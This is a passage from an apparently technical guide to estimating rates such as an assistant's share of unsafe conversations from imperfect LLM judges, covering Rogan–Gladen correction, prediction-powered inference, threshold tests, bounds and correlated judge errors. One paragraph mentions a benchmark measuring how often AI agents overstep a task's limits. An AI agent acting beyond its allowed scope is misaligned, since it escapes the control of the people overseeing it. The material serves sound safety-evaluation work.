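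The formula is unreliable when the calibration set is small or the judge made almost no mistakes on it. If the judge had passed all 150 safe cases, the specificity term would be zero, as though the evaluators knew specificity exactly. Lee and colleagues therefore add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each class of calibration case before computing the interval, and make a similar adjustment to the observed rate. For A, the adjusted interval is 1.6 to 12.8 percent. They tested the method in 10,000 simulated evaluations, each with 1,000 judged responses and 200 calibration cases. The adjusted interval contained the true rate close to 95 percent of the time, whatever the true rate. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except at the few true rates where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel.

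### When the raw rate is closer to the truth

The whole variance is divided by J², so halving J roughly doubles the width of the interval. A judge's overall accuracy gives little idea of its J. If 5 percent of conversations are unsafe, a judge that passes everything is right 95 percent of the time, but its J is zero.

The raw rate is biased. Correcting it leaves little bias but adds noise, so the estimate improves only if the reduction in bias outweighs the added noise. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis in which the epidemiologist Matthias Greiner showed that the corrected rate can have a larger mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) than the raw rate.

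If A's true rate is 7.7 percent, the raw rate's typical error is 4.4 points, nearly all of it bias, and the corrected rate's is 2.7 points, so the correction is worthwhile. With fewer than about 60 calibration cases in the same proportions, the raw rate would be closer to the true rate on average. The raw rate would also be closer if the true rate were about 27 percent, where this judge's misses and false alarms cancel. Its typical error there would be 1.4 points, against 3.1 for the corrected rate. But the evaluators know where these errors cancel only because they measured the judge's error rates.

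### Taking the labels from the log itself

The calibration set for A is a separate collection of conversations, a quarter of which are unsafe. If the evaluators instead draw the human-labeled cases at random from A's log, they can use methods that estimate the rate more precisely with the same number of labels.

Suppose that humans label 200 random conversations out of the 1,000:

| | Human label: unsafe | Human label: safe | Total |
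|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Judge passes | 2 | 174 | 176 |
| Total | 15 | 185 | 200 |

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how far the judge's rate is off in the labeled sample and subtracts that error from the judge's rate in the rest of the log. It doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. In the labeled sample, the judge flagged 24 conversations and the humans flagged 15, so the judge's rate is 4.5 percentage points too high. The judge flagged 12.0 percent of the other 800 conversations, which gives an estimate of 7.5 percent.

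PPI counts each flag as a whole unsafe conversation, even though only 13 of 24 flags were right. A later version, PPI++, starts from the human rate and adds only part of the judge's information:

θ = human rate in the sample + λ · (judge's rate in the rest of the log − judge's rate in the sample)

The weight λ is chosen to minimize the variance, and here it is about 0.42. All the methods happen to give 7.5 percent in this example because the judge flagged 12 percent of both the labeled and the unlabeled conversations. Their intervals differ:

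| Method, using the same 200 labels | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.4% to 12.6% |
| PPI | 3.4% to 11.6% |
| Human labels alone | 3.8% to 11.2% |
| PPI++ | 4.5% to 10.5% |

Ignoring the judge gives a narrower interval than Rogan–Gladen or plain PPI. Only PPI++, of the methods here, benefits from the judge's other 800 labels.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this order among the three corrections holds generally. In large samples, PPI is at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen, and well-tuned PPI++ is at least as precise as PPI. They also derive an efficient estimator, which has the smallest variance any well-behaved method can reach with such data. For yes-or-no labels, the estimate is the share of flags that are right times the flag rate, plus the share of passes that are wrong times the pass rate. In the example,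 this is (13/24) × 12 percent + (2/176) × 88 percent, or 7.5 percent again. The same calculation scaled up the rows of A's table when humans sampled by the judge's verdict. In large samples, PPI++ and unconstrained maximum likelihood are as precise as the efficient estimator.

Chen, Lu and colleagues also compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. For each pair of models, they used 10 percent of the votes (41 to 49) as human labels and two language models as judges. The average width of the 90 percent intervals for the win rate was 76 to 96 points with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 27 to 30 with PPI++ and the efficient estimator. Both judges were poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. By the standard formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval 24 to 26 points wide, so using the judges doesn't seem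 to have narrowed the intervals at all. The experiment is good evidence that Rogan–Gladen fails with a weak judge, but it doesn't show that the other methods make a weak judge useful.

Fiedler explains the difference. As J approaches zero, so does the best λ, and PPI++ falls back on the human labels. Rogan–Gladen has no such fallback and divides by a number close to zero.

### What happens when the labels come from elsewhere

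PPI and related methods need labeled cases that resemble the log in every relevant way, including the share that is unsafe. The original calibration set for A doesn't meet this requirement. The judge made 9 false alarms and 8 misses on those 200 cases, so its errors almost cancel, and PPI would lower the judge's rate by only half a point, to 11.5 percent. PPI++ would give a worse estimate of A's true rate, about 16 percent, because it starts from the set's human-labeled rate of 25 percent, which results from how the evaluators chose the cases.

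Rogan–Gladen gives 7.7 percent because it requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity carry over. Fiedler shows that PPI++ becomes the same estimator when λ = 1/J. For A, this gives 0.25 + (0.12 − 0.255)/0.78 = 0.077. Using labels from elsewhere therefore requires the factor 1/J, which makes the estimate unstable.

Simulations confirm the advantage. Lee and colleagues held the true rate in the test data at 50 percent and varied it in the calibration data from 25 to 75 percent. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased, but PPI did not. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) similarly compared Rogan–Gladen with its own method, which calibrates the judge's continuous scores and needs fewer labels when the two sets match. When 30 or 70 percent of calibration cases were positive, that method was off by 14 points in either direction, while Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. In these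 simulations, the judge had the same error rates on both sets. Evaluators have to check whether this holds for real data, and they rely on the same assumption when they reuse one calibration set for several systems.

Switching to PPI doesn't remove the need for that check. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the human-audited cases came from a set of 288, separate from the 300 target cases. Using the audit as PPI's correction term would have required the same unsupported assumption that the scorer's errors carry over from one set to the other.

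PPI also needs enough human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested nine PPI-based significance tests in about 3.7 million simulated trials with no real difference, and their false positive rates stayed near the intended level. The accompanying software does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels, partly because earlier work had found that PPI can do worse than classical methods when labels are very scarce. Fifteen labels are far too few for a rare outcome. If the true rate of unsafe conversations is 7.7 percent, a random sample of 15 has a 30 percent chance of containing no unsafe ones.

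### Whether the judge is worth using

If humans have to label cases anyway, evaluators should ask whether the judge adds anything. Lee and colleagues compare Rogan–Gladen, with an unlimited number of judged cases, to a plain human rate based on the same number of labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the judge helps only when the true rate lies within a certain range:

| Sensitivity and specificity | True rates at which the judge helps |
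|---|---|
| 0.85 | none |
| 0.90 | 17% to 83% |
| 0.95 | 6% to 94% |
| 0.99 | 1% to 99% |

As a rule of thumb for accurate judges, the judge's error rate must be lower than the rate it is meant to measure. Many safety metrics don't meet this condition. For example, if the true rate is 2 percent and the judge is right 95 percent of the time on both positive and negative cases, Rogan–Gladen would give a wider interval than the human labels alone.

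Lee and colleagues tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to help. One judge did help on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

Even at moderate rates, the gain can be small. *SALUS* (2026) uses language-model agents to find faulty tasks in benchmarks that ask a model to translate questions into database queries. Its creators labeled 200 random tasks from each benchmark and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to the share of tasks the agents flagged in the full set. For one version of the BIRD benchmark, they estimated that 39 percent of tasks had errors, with an interval of 33 to 45 percent. At that rate, the 200 human labels alone would have given an interval of about 32 to 46 percent.

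PPI++ can set λ to zero, so in large samples its estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone.

### Testing a rate against a threshold

Sometimes evaluators only need to decide whether a system's unsafe rate is below a limit, for instance before release, rather than estimate the rate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this decision in *Noisy but Valid*. The test assumes that the system is over the limit and certifies the system only if the data make that implausible.

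The test first translates the limit t on the true rate into a limit on the observed rate:

p_t = (1 − Sp) + t · J

It then lowers that figure to allow for chance, both in the log and in the calibration set. For a 5 percent risk of certifying a system that is exactly at the limit, the cutoff is:

c = p_t − 1.645 · √[p_t(1 − p_t)/n + (1 − t)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁]

If the limit for assistant A is 10 percent, the matching observed rate is 13.8 percent and the cutoff is 10.3 percent. The judge flagged 12.0 percent, so A fails, even though its corrected rate of 7.7 percent is below the limit. With a limit of 15 percent, the cutoff is 14.1 percent and A passes.

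This judge works poorly for strict limits. For a limit of 4 percent, the cutoff is 5.7 percent, but the judge flags 6 percent of safe conversations, so even a perfectly safe assistant would usually fail. Human labels alone would work better. If reviewers read 200 random conversations from that assistant and found nothing unsafe, they could certify that its unsafe rate is below 1.5 percent. Feng and colleagues derive the general condition under which the judge beats a human-only test, which is harder to meet for safer systems.

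Feng and colleagues prove an approximate guarantee on false certification, bounding it by the chosen risk plus a term that shrinks as the log and the calibration set grow. They acknowledge that the underlying normal approximation may be poor when the calibration set is very small or failures are rare, and failures are often rare in safety work. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot responses, their test kept false certifications at about 5 percent. With a good judge, it certified more of the acceptable systems than a human-only test did, though PPI-based tests usually certified more still. All of these tests certified fewer acceptable systems than an idealized test given the judge's exact error rates, and the gap shows how much power is lost by estimating those rates from a small calibration set. Feng and colleagues still prefer to model sensitivity and specificity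 because evaluators can use the values to identify what is wrong with a judge and choose a better one.

### Limiting the judge's error rates

Rogan–Gladen fixes sensitivity and specificity at their calibration-set values, even if these imply a negative rate. Maximum likelihood instead finds the values of θ, Se and Sp that make the calibration table and the judge's flags in the log jointly most probable. Like PPI, it assumes that the calibration cases are a random sample from the same population.

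Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, add limits on the judge's error rates so that a small calibration set cannot push them to implausible values. The limits can come from outside knowledge, such as earlier validation of the same judge, but in their experiments the researchers took them from the calibration set itself. For each error rate, they used the range that contains it with 75 percent probability, given the labels. Limits set this way add no new information and help by making the estimate more stable.

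Mean squared error fell modestly, by up to about 9 percent compared with PPI++ and the efficient estimator, which is roughly what 10 percent more human labels would achieve. A version that splits the responses by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group reduced mean squared error by up to about 30 percent. Both reductions were largest when there were few human labels.

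Wrong limits cause a bias that more data won't remove. If the judge's specificity is 0.94 and an analyst assumes it is at least 0.96, more judged conversations will only bring A's estimate closer to 10 percent. Shen and colleagues show that a slightly wrong limit can improve the estimate in a small sample, where it reduces noise by more than it adds bias, but makes the estimate worse in a large one. An analyst who has a range for each error rate but no estimate needs bounds instead.

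### The correction in use

*ScopeBench* (2026) measures how often AI agents overstep the limits of a task. A program can verify some violations with certainty, so the correction applies only to runs in which the program found none. If the program finds violations in a share v of runs and the judge flags a share q of the rest, the corrected total is:

v + (1 − v) · (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

*ScopeBench* reports the corrected figure beside the uncorrected one, as a sensitivity analysis. This is sensible because the error rates came from a pilot audit.

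A study of AI peer reviewers illustrates the whole procedure and how much a result can depend on a few labels. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI reviewers repeat one another more than human reviewers do. They collected criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and formed 65,704 pairs of criticisms, each pair about the same paper. The language model GPT-5.4 judged whether the two criticisms made the same point, so a "positive" here is a matching pair.

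In the calibration set of 164 pairs, the judge correctly labeled 61 of 70 matching pairs (Se = 0.871) and 91 of 94 non-matching ones (Sp = 0.968). The corrected rate is therefore (p − 0.032) / 0.840, and Kim and colleagues set it to zero if p is below 0.032.

Pairs from the same paper are not independent, so they could not use the delta-method formula as it stands and used a bootstrap with 10,000 rounds instead. In each round, they drew 82 papers at random with replacement and recomputed the observed rate. They also drew new values of sensitivity and specificity from binomial distributions based on the calibration counts, and applied the correction. The middle 95 percent of the results formed the interval. Such simulations produce some impossible draws, and one way to handle them is to set negative results to zero.

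| Pairs of criticisms from | Observed rate | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% to 7.7% |
| A human and an AI reviewer | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
| Two different AI reviewers | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |

The correction almost halves the lowest rate and leaves the highest nearly unchanged, because this judge's false positives and false negatives cancel at a true rate of about 20 percent. After the correction, AI reviewers appear to overlap with one another about six times as much as humans do, up from three and a half times.

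That factor of six depends on just three false alarms among 94 pairs. With one false alarm, the corrected rate for two humans would have been 5.7 percent and the factor about four. With five, the rate would have been 0.8 percent and the factor more than twenty. Uncertainty about specificity alone gives the human rate a margin of about 4 points, which is nearly all of the reported interval.

The calibration set also contained no pairs from two human reviewers, so the estimate that changed most relied on error rates from other kinds of pair. Kim and colleagues assume that these rates apply to human pairs too, which they call plausible but untested. The assumption may not hold, because the two sets of pairs seem to differ in difficulty. In 27 of the 94 non-matching calibration pairs (29 percent), both criticisms concerned the same part of the paper, which presumably makes them harder to tell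 apart. The judge put only about 9 percent of non-matching human pairs in that group. If most false alarms occur on such pairs, the judge's specificity on human pairs is higher than 0.968 and the correction subtracts too much. The finding that AI reviewers overlap more than humans would still hold, since even the uncorrected rates differ by a factor of more than three.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on where the human labels come from:

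| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| Humans can label a random sample of the log | PPI++ or the efficient estimator |
| Humans label flagged and passed cases at different rates | Weight each group by its size in the log |
| The labels come from another set on which the judge has the same error rates | Rogan–Gladen with the adjusted interval of Lee and colleagues |
| The labels are random but few, and there are trustworthy limits on the judge's errors | Constrained maximum likelihood |
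| The question is whether the rate is below a limit | A PPI-based test with random labels; the test of Feng and colleagues if the labels come from elsewhere |
| Unsafe cases are rarer than the judge's false alarms | Human labels from the log, with the judge at most deciding which cases to sample more heavily |

For assistant A alone, the evaluators would have done better to spend their 200 labels on a random sample of its log.

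## Bounding a rate when the error rates are uncertain

The Rogan–Gladen correction needs one value for sensitivity and one for specificity. Evaluators may doubt that the values from their calibration set apply to assistant A's log but still have grounds for assuming a minimum for each. Suppose they have checked the judge on several other logs, and its sensitivity was always at least 0.80 and its specificity at least 0.90. If they assume the same minimums hold for A's log, they can narrow the true rate to a range of values.

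Econometricians call this partial identification. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) defines a quantity as partially identified if the data and assumptions narrow its possible values to a set smaller than the full logical range but larger than a single point.

### Bounds from a minimum accuracy

Let a be the minimum sensitivity and b the minimum specificity. The observed rate is still p = θ · Se + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp), and Chen and colleagues derive one bound on θ from each extreme of the judge's possible error rates.

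For the upper bound, false alarms can only add to p. The unsafe cases alone contribute at least θ · a, so p ≥ θ · a, and θ can be at most p/a. For the lower bound, the judge flags at most all of the unsafe cases and a share 1 − b of the safe ones, so p ≤ θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b). Solving for θ gives the other side:

(p + b − 1)/b ≤ θ ≤ p/a

For A, with p = 0.12, a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, the true rate lies between 0.02/0.9 and 0.12/0.8, or 2.2 to 15 percent. Every rate in this range is possible. For instance, a true rate of 5 percent would give p = 0.12 if the judge had a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of about 0.918. Narrowing the range requires more data or stronger assumptions.

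If the minimums come from a calibration set, Chen and colleagues recommend using lower confidence limits rather than the estimates. The lower limits from A's calibration set are 0.71 for sensitivity and 0.89 for specificity, which give a range of 1.1 to 16.9 percent for the true rate. Allowing for sampling error in the log as well, by using 10 and 14 percent instead of 12, widens the range to between 0 and about 20 percent.

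Evaluators who trust the calibration set can also use the upper ends of its intervals, 0.92 and 0.97. The lowest possible rate then comes from the highest sensitivity and the lowest specificity, and the highest rate comes from the reverse. With p at 12 percent, the range is 1.2 to 13.2 percent. The upper bound falls because specificity is now capped below 1, so the judge must raise some false alarms.

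If the human labels are imperfect, the possible values of sensitivity and specificity may depend on each other. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) shows that the possible pairs then have a linear structure, and that ignoring this structure makes the bounds on the true rate wider than necessary.

### Why more judges don't settle the rate

Chen and colleagues' proof that verdicts alone leave the true rate completely open takes two lines and holds for any number of judges. Let u be any pattern of verdicts, such as "the first three judges flag and the others pass". Let P(u) be its share of the whole log, P₁(u) its share of the unsafe conversations and P₀(u) its share of the safe ones. Then:

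P(u) = θ · P₁(u) + (1 − θ) · P₀(u)

If P₁(u) = P₀(u) = P(u) for every pattern u, the right-hand side equals P(u) for any θ, so the verdicts are compatible with every true rate from 0 to 1.

The proof uses hypothetical judges whose verdicts are unrelated to safety. These judges could still agree almost perfectly, for example because they all react to the word "knife". Agreement is therefore evidence that judges respond to the same thing, which need not be danger.

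Assuming that unsafe conversations receive at least as many flags as safe ones does not help either, because judges whose flags are unrelated to safety flag both equally often, which meets this condition. Chen and colleagues also show that if a procedure always returns a confidence interval, and that interval must contain the true rate 95 percent of the time however bad the judges are, it has to return the whole range from 0 to 100 percent at least 90 percent of the time. This holds for any sample size. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves a related limit for ratings with several levels, which averaging over judges cannot overcome.

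### Recovering error rates from agreement

The Dawid–Skene method avoids this result by assuming that judges' errors are independent, so that judges agree more often than chance only because their labels are all correlated with the true labels.

Three judges provide just enough data to estimate the seven unknowns, which are the true rate, three sensitivities and three specificities. Their verdicts can form eight patterns, whose shares must add up to 1, so the log gives seven independent numbers. With two judges, there are only three such numbers for five unknowns.

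Ameur and colleagues give the formulas. Let c₁₂ be the covariance of the first two judges' verdicts, which is the share of cases that both flag minus the product of their flag rates. Let T be the average product of all three judges' deviations from their own flag rates. If the errors are independent and every judge is better than chance, then:

c₁₂ = θ(1 − θ) · J₁J₂

T = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ) · J₁J₂J₃

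The other two pairs follow the same pattern as c₁₂. Dividing T² by the product of the three covariances cancels every J:

T² / (c₁₂ · c₁₃ · c₂₃) = (1 − 2θ)² / [θ(1 − θ)]

We can count every quantity on the left side of the equation from the log. The equation has two solutions, one on each side of 50 percent, and the sign of T determines which one is correct.

If the judges share a weakness, the estimated rate can be badly wrong with nothing in the verdicts to reveal it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 conversations are unsafe and another 100 are harmless questions about kitchen knives. Three judges each flag any of these 150 conversations with probability 0.8, independently of one another, and flag nothing else. Each judge then has an observed rate of about 12 percent. The Dawid–Skene model fits the verdicts perfectly, but its estimates are that 15 percent of conversations are unsafe, when the true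 rate is 5 percent, and that the judges never raise a false alarm. Adding a fourth judge with the same weakness would make these wrong estimates look better supported.

Real judges' errors are also correlated. Chen and colleagues use data in which GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 labeled 1,000 responses as toxic or not, and experts determined the true labels. If the models erred independently at their individual rates, about 4.5 percent of the toxic responses would be missed by all three, and about 0.3 percent of the others would be wrongly flagged by all three. The actual figures were 14.2 and 4.3 percent. Putting the published verdict patterns into the formula above gives a toxic share of 51 percent, but the experts found 65 percent. The same calculation estimates that GPT-4 caught 97 percent of toxic responses, but it caught 80 percent.

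### When independence is defensible

*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) gives two common reasons why medical tests make errors on the same patients. The tests may rely on the same mechanism, or severe cases may be easier for every test to detect. Both reasons apply to language-model judges, which share much of their training data and tend to be more accurate on blatant cases than on borderline ones.

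Keddie and colleagues simulated five tests, four of which had related errors among infected people. When they modeled all the errors as independent, the 95 percent interval for the fifth test's specificity contained the true value only 8 percent of the time. Assuming independence was still better than treating the fifth test as perfect, and allowing for dependence among infected people reduced precision only slightly.

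A common measure of dependence among n judges is the effective number of independent judges, n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ], where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many judges there are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time.

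A third of Kohli's items were those on which human annotators disagreed most, and "wrong" meant differing from the human majority, so results may be better on clearer items. But item difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall from independence, and a separate test on pairs of responses gave an effective number of 2.0.

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't reliably prevent correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among models from the same developer. But when Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) compared newer models on pairs of responses in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). The average correlation among GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was 0.56, though each was more than 90 percent accurate.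 Pairing a leading model with a weaker open-weight one lowered the correlation to 0.07. Using a different type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and decision models, another kind of automatic judge.

Independence is easiest to defend when the judges work by different means and the cases are about equally hard. A program that checks whether an agent deleted a file and a person who reads the agent's messages might qualify. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid–Skene, which assumes independence, for language models that agree poorly. But poor agreement is not a good reason to assume independence, because two judges on a panel that often disagrees can still share mistakes. In an example from *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising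 Models* (2026), two of three judges have similar training data, and a calculation that assumes independence picks the wrong label even though it uses each judge's correct error rates.

Evaluators can test the independence assumption directly only by comparing the judges' errors on cases with trusted labels. Evaluators who have such labels can usually use them to calibrate a judge instead, which doesn't require the assumption. Ameur and colleagues therefore recommend a random human audit as the default and a panel of judges as a sensitivity analysis.

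Ameur and colleagues also show how to relax the independence assumption gradually. The analyst lets the observed covariances differ from those implied by independence by up to a stated amount, then collects every true rate that still fits. In their example, an agent's true success rate was 52.5 percent and the estimate under independence was 50.2 percent. An allowance that matched the simulated dependence gave a range of 41.3 to 59.7 percent. The size of the allowance has to come from evidence outside the panel, such as human labels. Without it, they advise showing how the estimate changes with the assumed dependence, and they advise against using the estimate to rank systems.

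### Getting tighter bounds from the same judges

Chen and colleagues' bounds need no assumption about dependence, and evaluators can often tighten them by keeping more of what the judges report. The first thing to keep is which judge said what. For the toxicity data, they compared bounds based on each model's own verdicts and accuracy with bounds based only on the number of flags per response and the models' average accuracy:

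| Minimum accuracy taken from | Number of flags only | Each model's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error rates | 34.8% to 73.1% (38 points wide) | 49.7% to 70.7% (21 points) |
| Lower confidence limits | 30.8% to 78.8% (48 points) | 46.8% to 74.4% (28 points) |

All four ranges contain the true 65 percent. The narrower ones are GPT-4's bounds, which the other two models do not tighten. Counting flags gives wider ranges because it averages GPT-4's sensitivity of 0.80 with Claude-2's 0.35. For another 28,194 responses, the data included only the counts, and the bounds were 55.4 to 100 percent.

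A graded score can also narrow the bounds, because its distribution contains information that a yes-or-no verdict lacks. If evaluators put five versions of the same question to one model, the share of "unsafe" answers is a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the average score is at least a among unsafe cases and at most 1 − b among safe ones. A true rate θ is then possible only if the highest-scoring fraction θ of cases averages at least a and the remaining cases average at most 1 − b. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues with a true rate of 65 percent and a and b both set to 0.7, the overall average score gave bounds of 38.3 to 81.2 percent. Using the full distribution of scores narrowed them to 47.9 to 78.4 percent.

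Evaluators can instead calibrate an event, such as "all three judges flag", by estimating the share of its cases that are unsafe. If that share is at least r, the true rate is at least r times the event's frequency. An event that indicates safety gives an upper bound in the same way. In A's log, the judge flagged 12 percent of conversations and passed 88 percent. Humans checked a sample of 100 from each group and found that 54 of the flagged conversations were unsafe and 99 of the passed ones were safe. The 95 percent intervals for these shares start at 0.44 and 0.946. The true rate is therefore at least 0.44 × 12 = 5.3 percent and at most 100 − 0.946 × 88 = 16.8 percent. If evaluators search through many events for the tightest bound, the confidence limits have to allow for the search.

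These shares are predictive values, so they must come from the log itself or from a log with a similar true rate. Using the 82 percent from A's original calibration set would wrongly imply that A's rate is at least 9.9 percent, when the corrected rate is 7.7 percent.

Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, found a similar problem in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020), which assumed that 60 to 90 percent of negative test results were right. Under that assumption, the infection rate among people tested could not be zero even if every test came back negative. With 10 percent of tests positive, it also implied that the tests caught only 22 to 53 percent of infections, which Stoye considers far too low. Stoye prefers to bound sensitivity, which doesn't restrict the infection rate in advance.

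### The specificity that would change the decision

Evaluators who need to make a decision can run a tipping-point analysis, in which they fix every unknown but one, set the result equal to the critical value, and solve for the remaining unknown. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* describes this as inverting a bound.

Suppose that the company will release A only if its true rate is below 5 percent. Setting θ to 0.05 in the equation for the observed rate and solving for specificity gives:

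Sp = 1 − (p − 0.05 · Se)/0.95

With a sensitivity of 0.84, this is 1 − 0.078/0.95, or about 0.918. A's true rate is below 5 percent only if the judge's specificity is lower than that. Feng and colleagues use the same equation in their test, but they take the judge's error rates as given and solve for the observed rate.

| Sensitivity | A is below 5% only if specificity is under |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.911 |
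| 0.80 | 0.916 |
| 0.84 | 0.918 |
| 0.90 | 0.921 |
| 1.00 | 0.926 |

Therefore, if the evaluators can defend a specificity of at least 0.93 for A's judge, they don't need to agree on its sensitivity, because A fails the threshold at any sensitivity.

The calibration set gives an estimated specificity of 0.94, but the interval of 0.89 to 0.97 includes the tipping point of 0.918. The judge made 9 false alarms on 150 safe cases, and 13 would have put A's corrected rate below 5 percent. A judge with a specificity of 0.918 would make 9 or fewer about one time in five. Raising the lower end of the interval to 0.918 would require about 600 safe calibration cases if the estimate stayed at 0.94. These calculations still leave out chance variation in the log.

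### The objection that bounds are too wide

Many researchers consider bounds too wide to be worth reporting. Manski traces the complaint to the statistician William Cochran, who helped propose worst-case calculations for surveys with missing answers and later dismissed the resulting bounds as too wide to be useful. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, for example, could only bound the share of people in Illinois who had been infected by April 6, 2020 between 0.1 and 51.7 percent.

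Manski replies that the width of the bounds shows how much the data and the credible assumptions leave undetermined. An analyst can always narrow the bounds by making stronger assumptions, but the conclusion then becomes less credible, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. People who disagree about the strong assumptions may still accept the weak ones, and so agree on the wider bounds.

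Wide bounds can also settle a question if every value in them gives the same answer. Stoye assumed only that tests caught 70 to 95 percent of infections among the people tested and that infected people were at least as likely as others to be tested. By mid-April 2020, this was enough to put Italy's infection fatality rate well above that of flu, contrary to some people's speculation early in the pandemic that COVID-19 was no deadlier. Similarly, bounds of 2.2 to 15 percent are enough to reject A if the limit is 2 percent and to accept it if the limit is 20 percent, but they leave the decision open if the limit is 5 percent.

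When the bounds leave a decision open, Manski discusses two rules for choosing. Suppose that A would replace an older assistant that the company knows to be unsafe in 9 percent of conversations. Under the maximin rule, the company chooses the option with the better worst case, so it keeps the older assistant, because A's rate could be 15 percent. Under the minimax-regret rule, it compares how far each option's unsafe rate could exceed the other's and chooses the option with the smaller possible excess. A's rate could be 6 points higher (15 − 9) and the older assistant's could be 6.8 points higher (9 − 2.2), so the company releases A. If it can divide its users between the two assistants, it gives A to 53 percent of them under the same rule, which limits the possible excess to 3.2 points.

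Both rules depend only on the ends of the range, which may be implausible. A's rate can reach 15 percent only if the judge never raises a false alarm, and the evaluators have already seen it raise nine. Part of the range's width comes from ignoring this evidence. The evaluators could use it by setting an upper limit on specificity or by assigning probabilities to specificity's possible values.

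## Comparing two systems when label errors differ

Besides correcting assistant A's rate, the evaluators want to know whether A is less safe than B. The judge flagged 12.0 percent of A's conversations and 7.0 percent of B's. Users chose their own assistant, but we assume for now that both logs contain the same kinds of conversation. Even then, the comparison depends on whether the judge has the same error rates on both assistants, which one pooled calibration set can't show.

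### When the judge errs equally on both systems

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both assistants, each observed rate is the same false-alarm floor, 1 − Sp, plus J times the true rate. Subtracting one from the other removes the floor:

p_A − p_B = J · (θ_A − θ_B)

The observed difference is J times the true difference, so it is smaller but has the right sign as long as the judge is better than chance. With J = 0.78, the observed difference of 5.0 points corrects to 6.4, and the corrected rates are 7.7 percent for A and 1.3 percent for B. The ratio of A's rate to B's changes far more, from 1.71 to 6.0, because false alarms had added about the same amount to both rates.

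The difference looks even more certain than A's own rate. The delta method gives an interval of 3.0 to 9.8 points for the difference, a margin of 3.4 points, compared with 5.3 for A alone. The margin is smaller because most of the uncertainty in A's rate came from specificity, which affects the difference only through J. But this precision depends entirely on the assumption that the error rates are equal.

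### When the error rates differ

Without that assumption, each system has its own bias, which is its false alarms minus its misses as a share of all its cases:

b = (1 − θ)(1 − Sp) − θ(1 − Se)

The observed difference equals the true difference plus b_A − b_B, the difference between the two systems' biases. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* applies this identity to comparisons between prompts, and epidemiologists have long known it from studies in which a test works better in one group than in another. The observed difference can therefore be too large, too small or of the wrong sign.

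Suppose that B's unsafe answers are more guarded in tone than A's, and that the judge misses half of them (sensitivity 0.50) but also raises fewer false alarms on B (specificity 0.98). B's corrected rate is then (0.07 − 0.02) / 0.48, or 10.4 percent, which makes B less safe than A even though the judge flagged far fewer of its conversations. The observed rate is 4.3 points too high for A and 3.4 points too low for B, so the difference (A minus B) appears to be +5.0 points when it is actually −2.7.

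Smaller departures also change the picture. B's corrected rate, to compare with A's 7.7 percent, is:

| Judge's sensitivity on B | Sp on B = 0.94 | Sp on B = 0.96 | Sp on B = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 1.3% | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| 0.67 | 1.6% | 4.8% | 7.7% |
| 0.50 | 2.3% | 6.5% | 10.4% |

A four-point gap in specificity removes three quarters of the difference between the assistants. At a specificity of 0.98, the ranking reverses once sensitivity on B falls below 0.67.

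Checking the judge's accuracy on each assistant would not reveal the problem, because the judge labels 93 percent of each assistant's conversations correctly even with the error rates that reverse the ranking.

### When attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss the same problem for attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a model to comply. They argue that a comparison is meaningful if the underlying quantities are comparable and each reported rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

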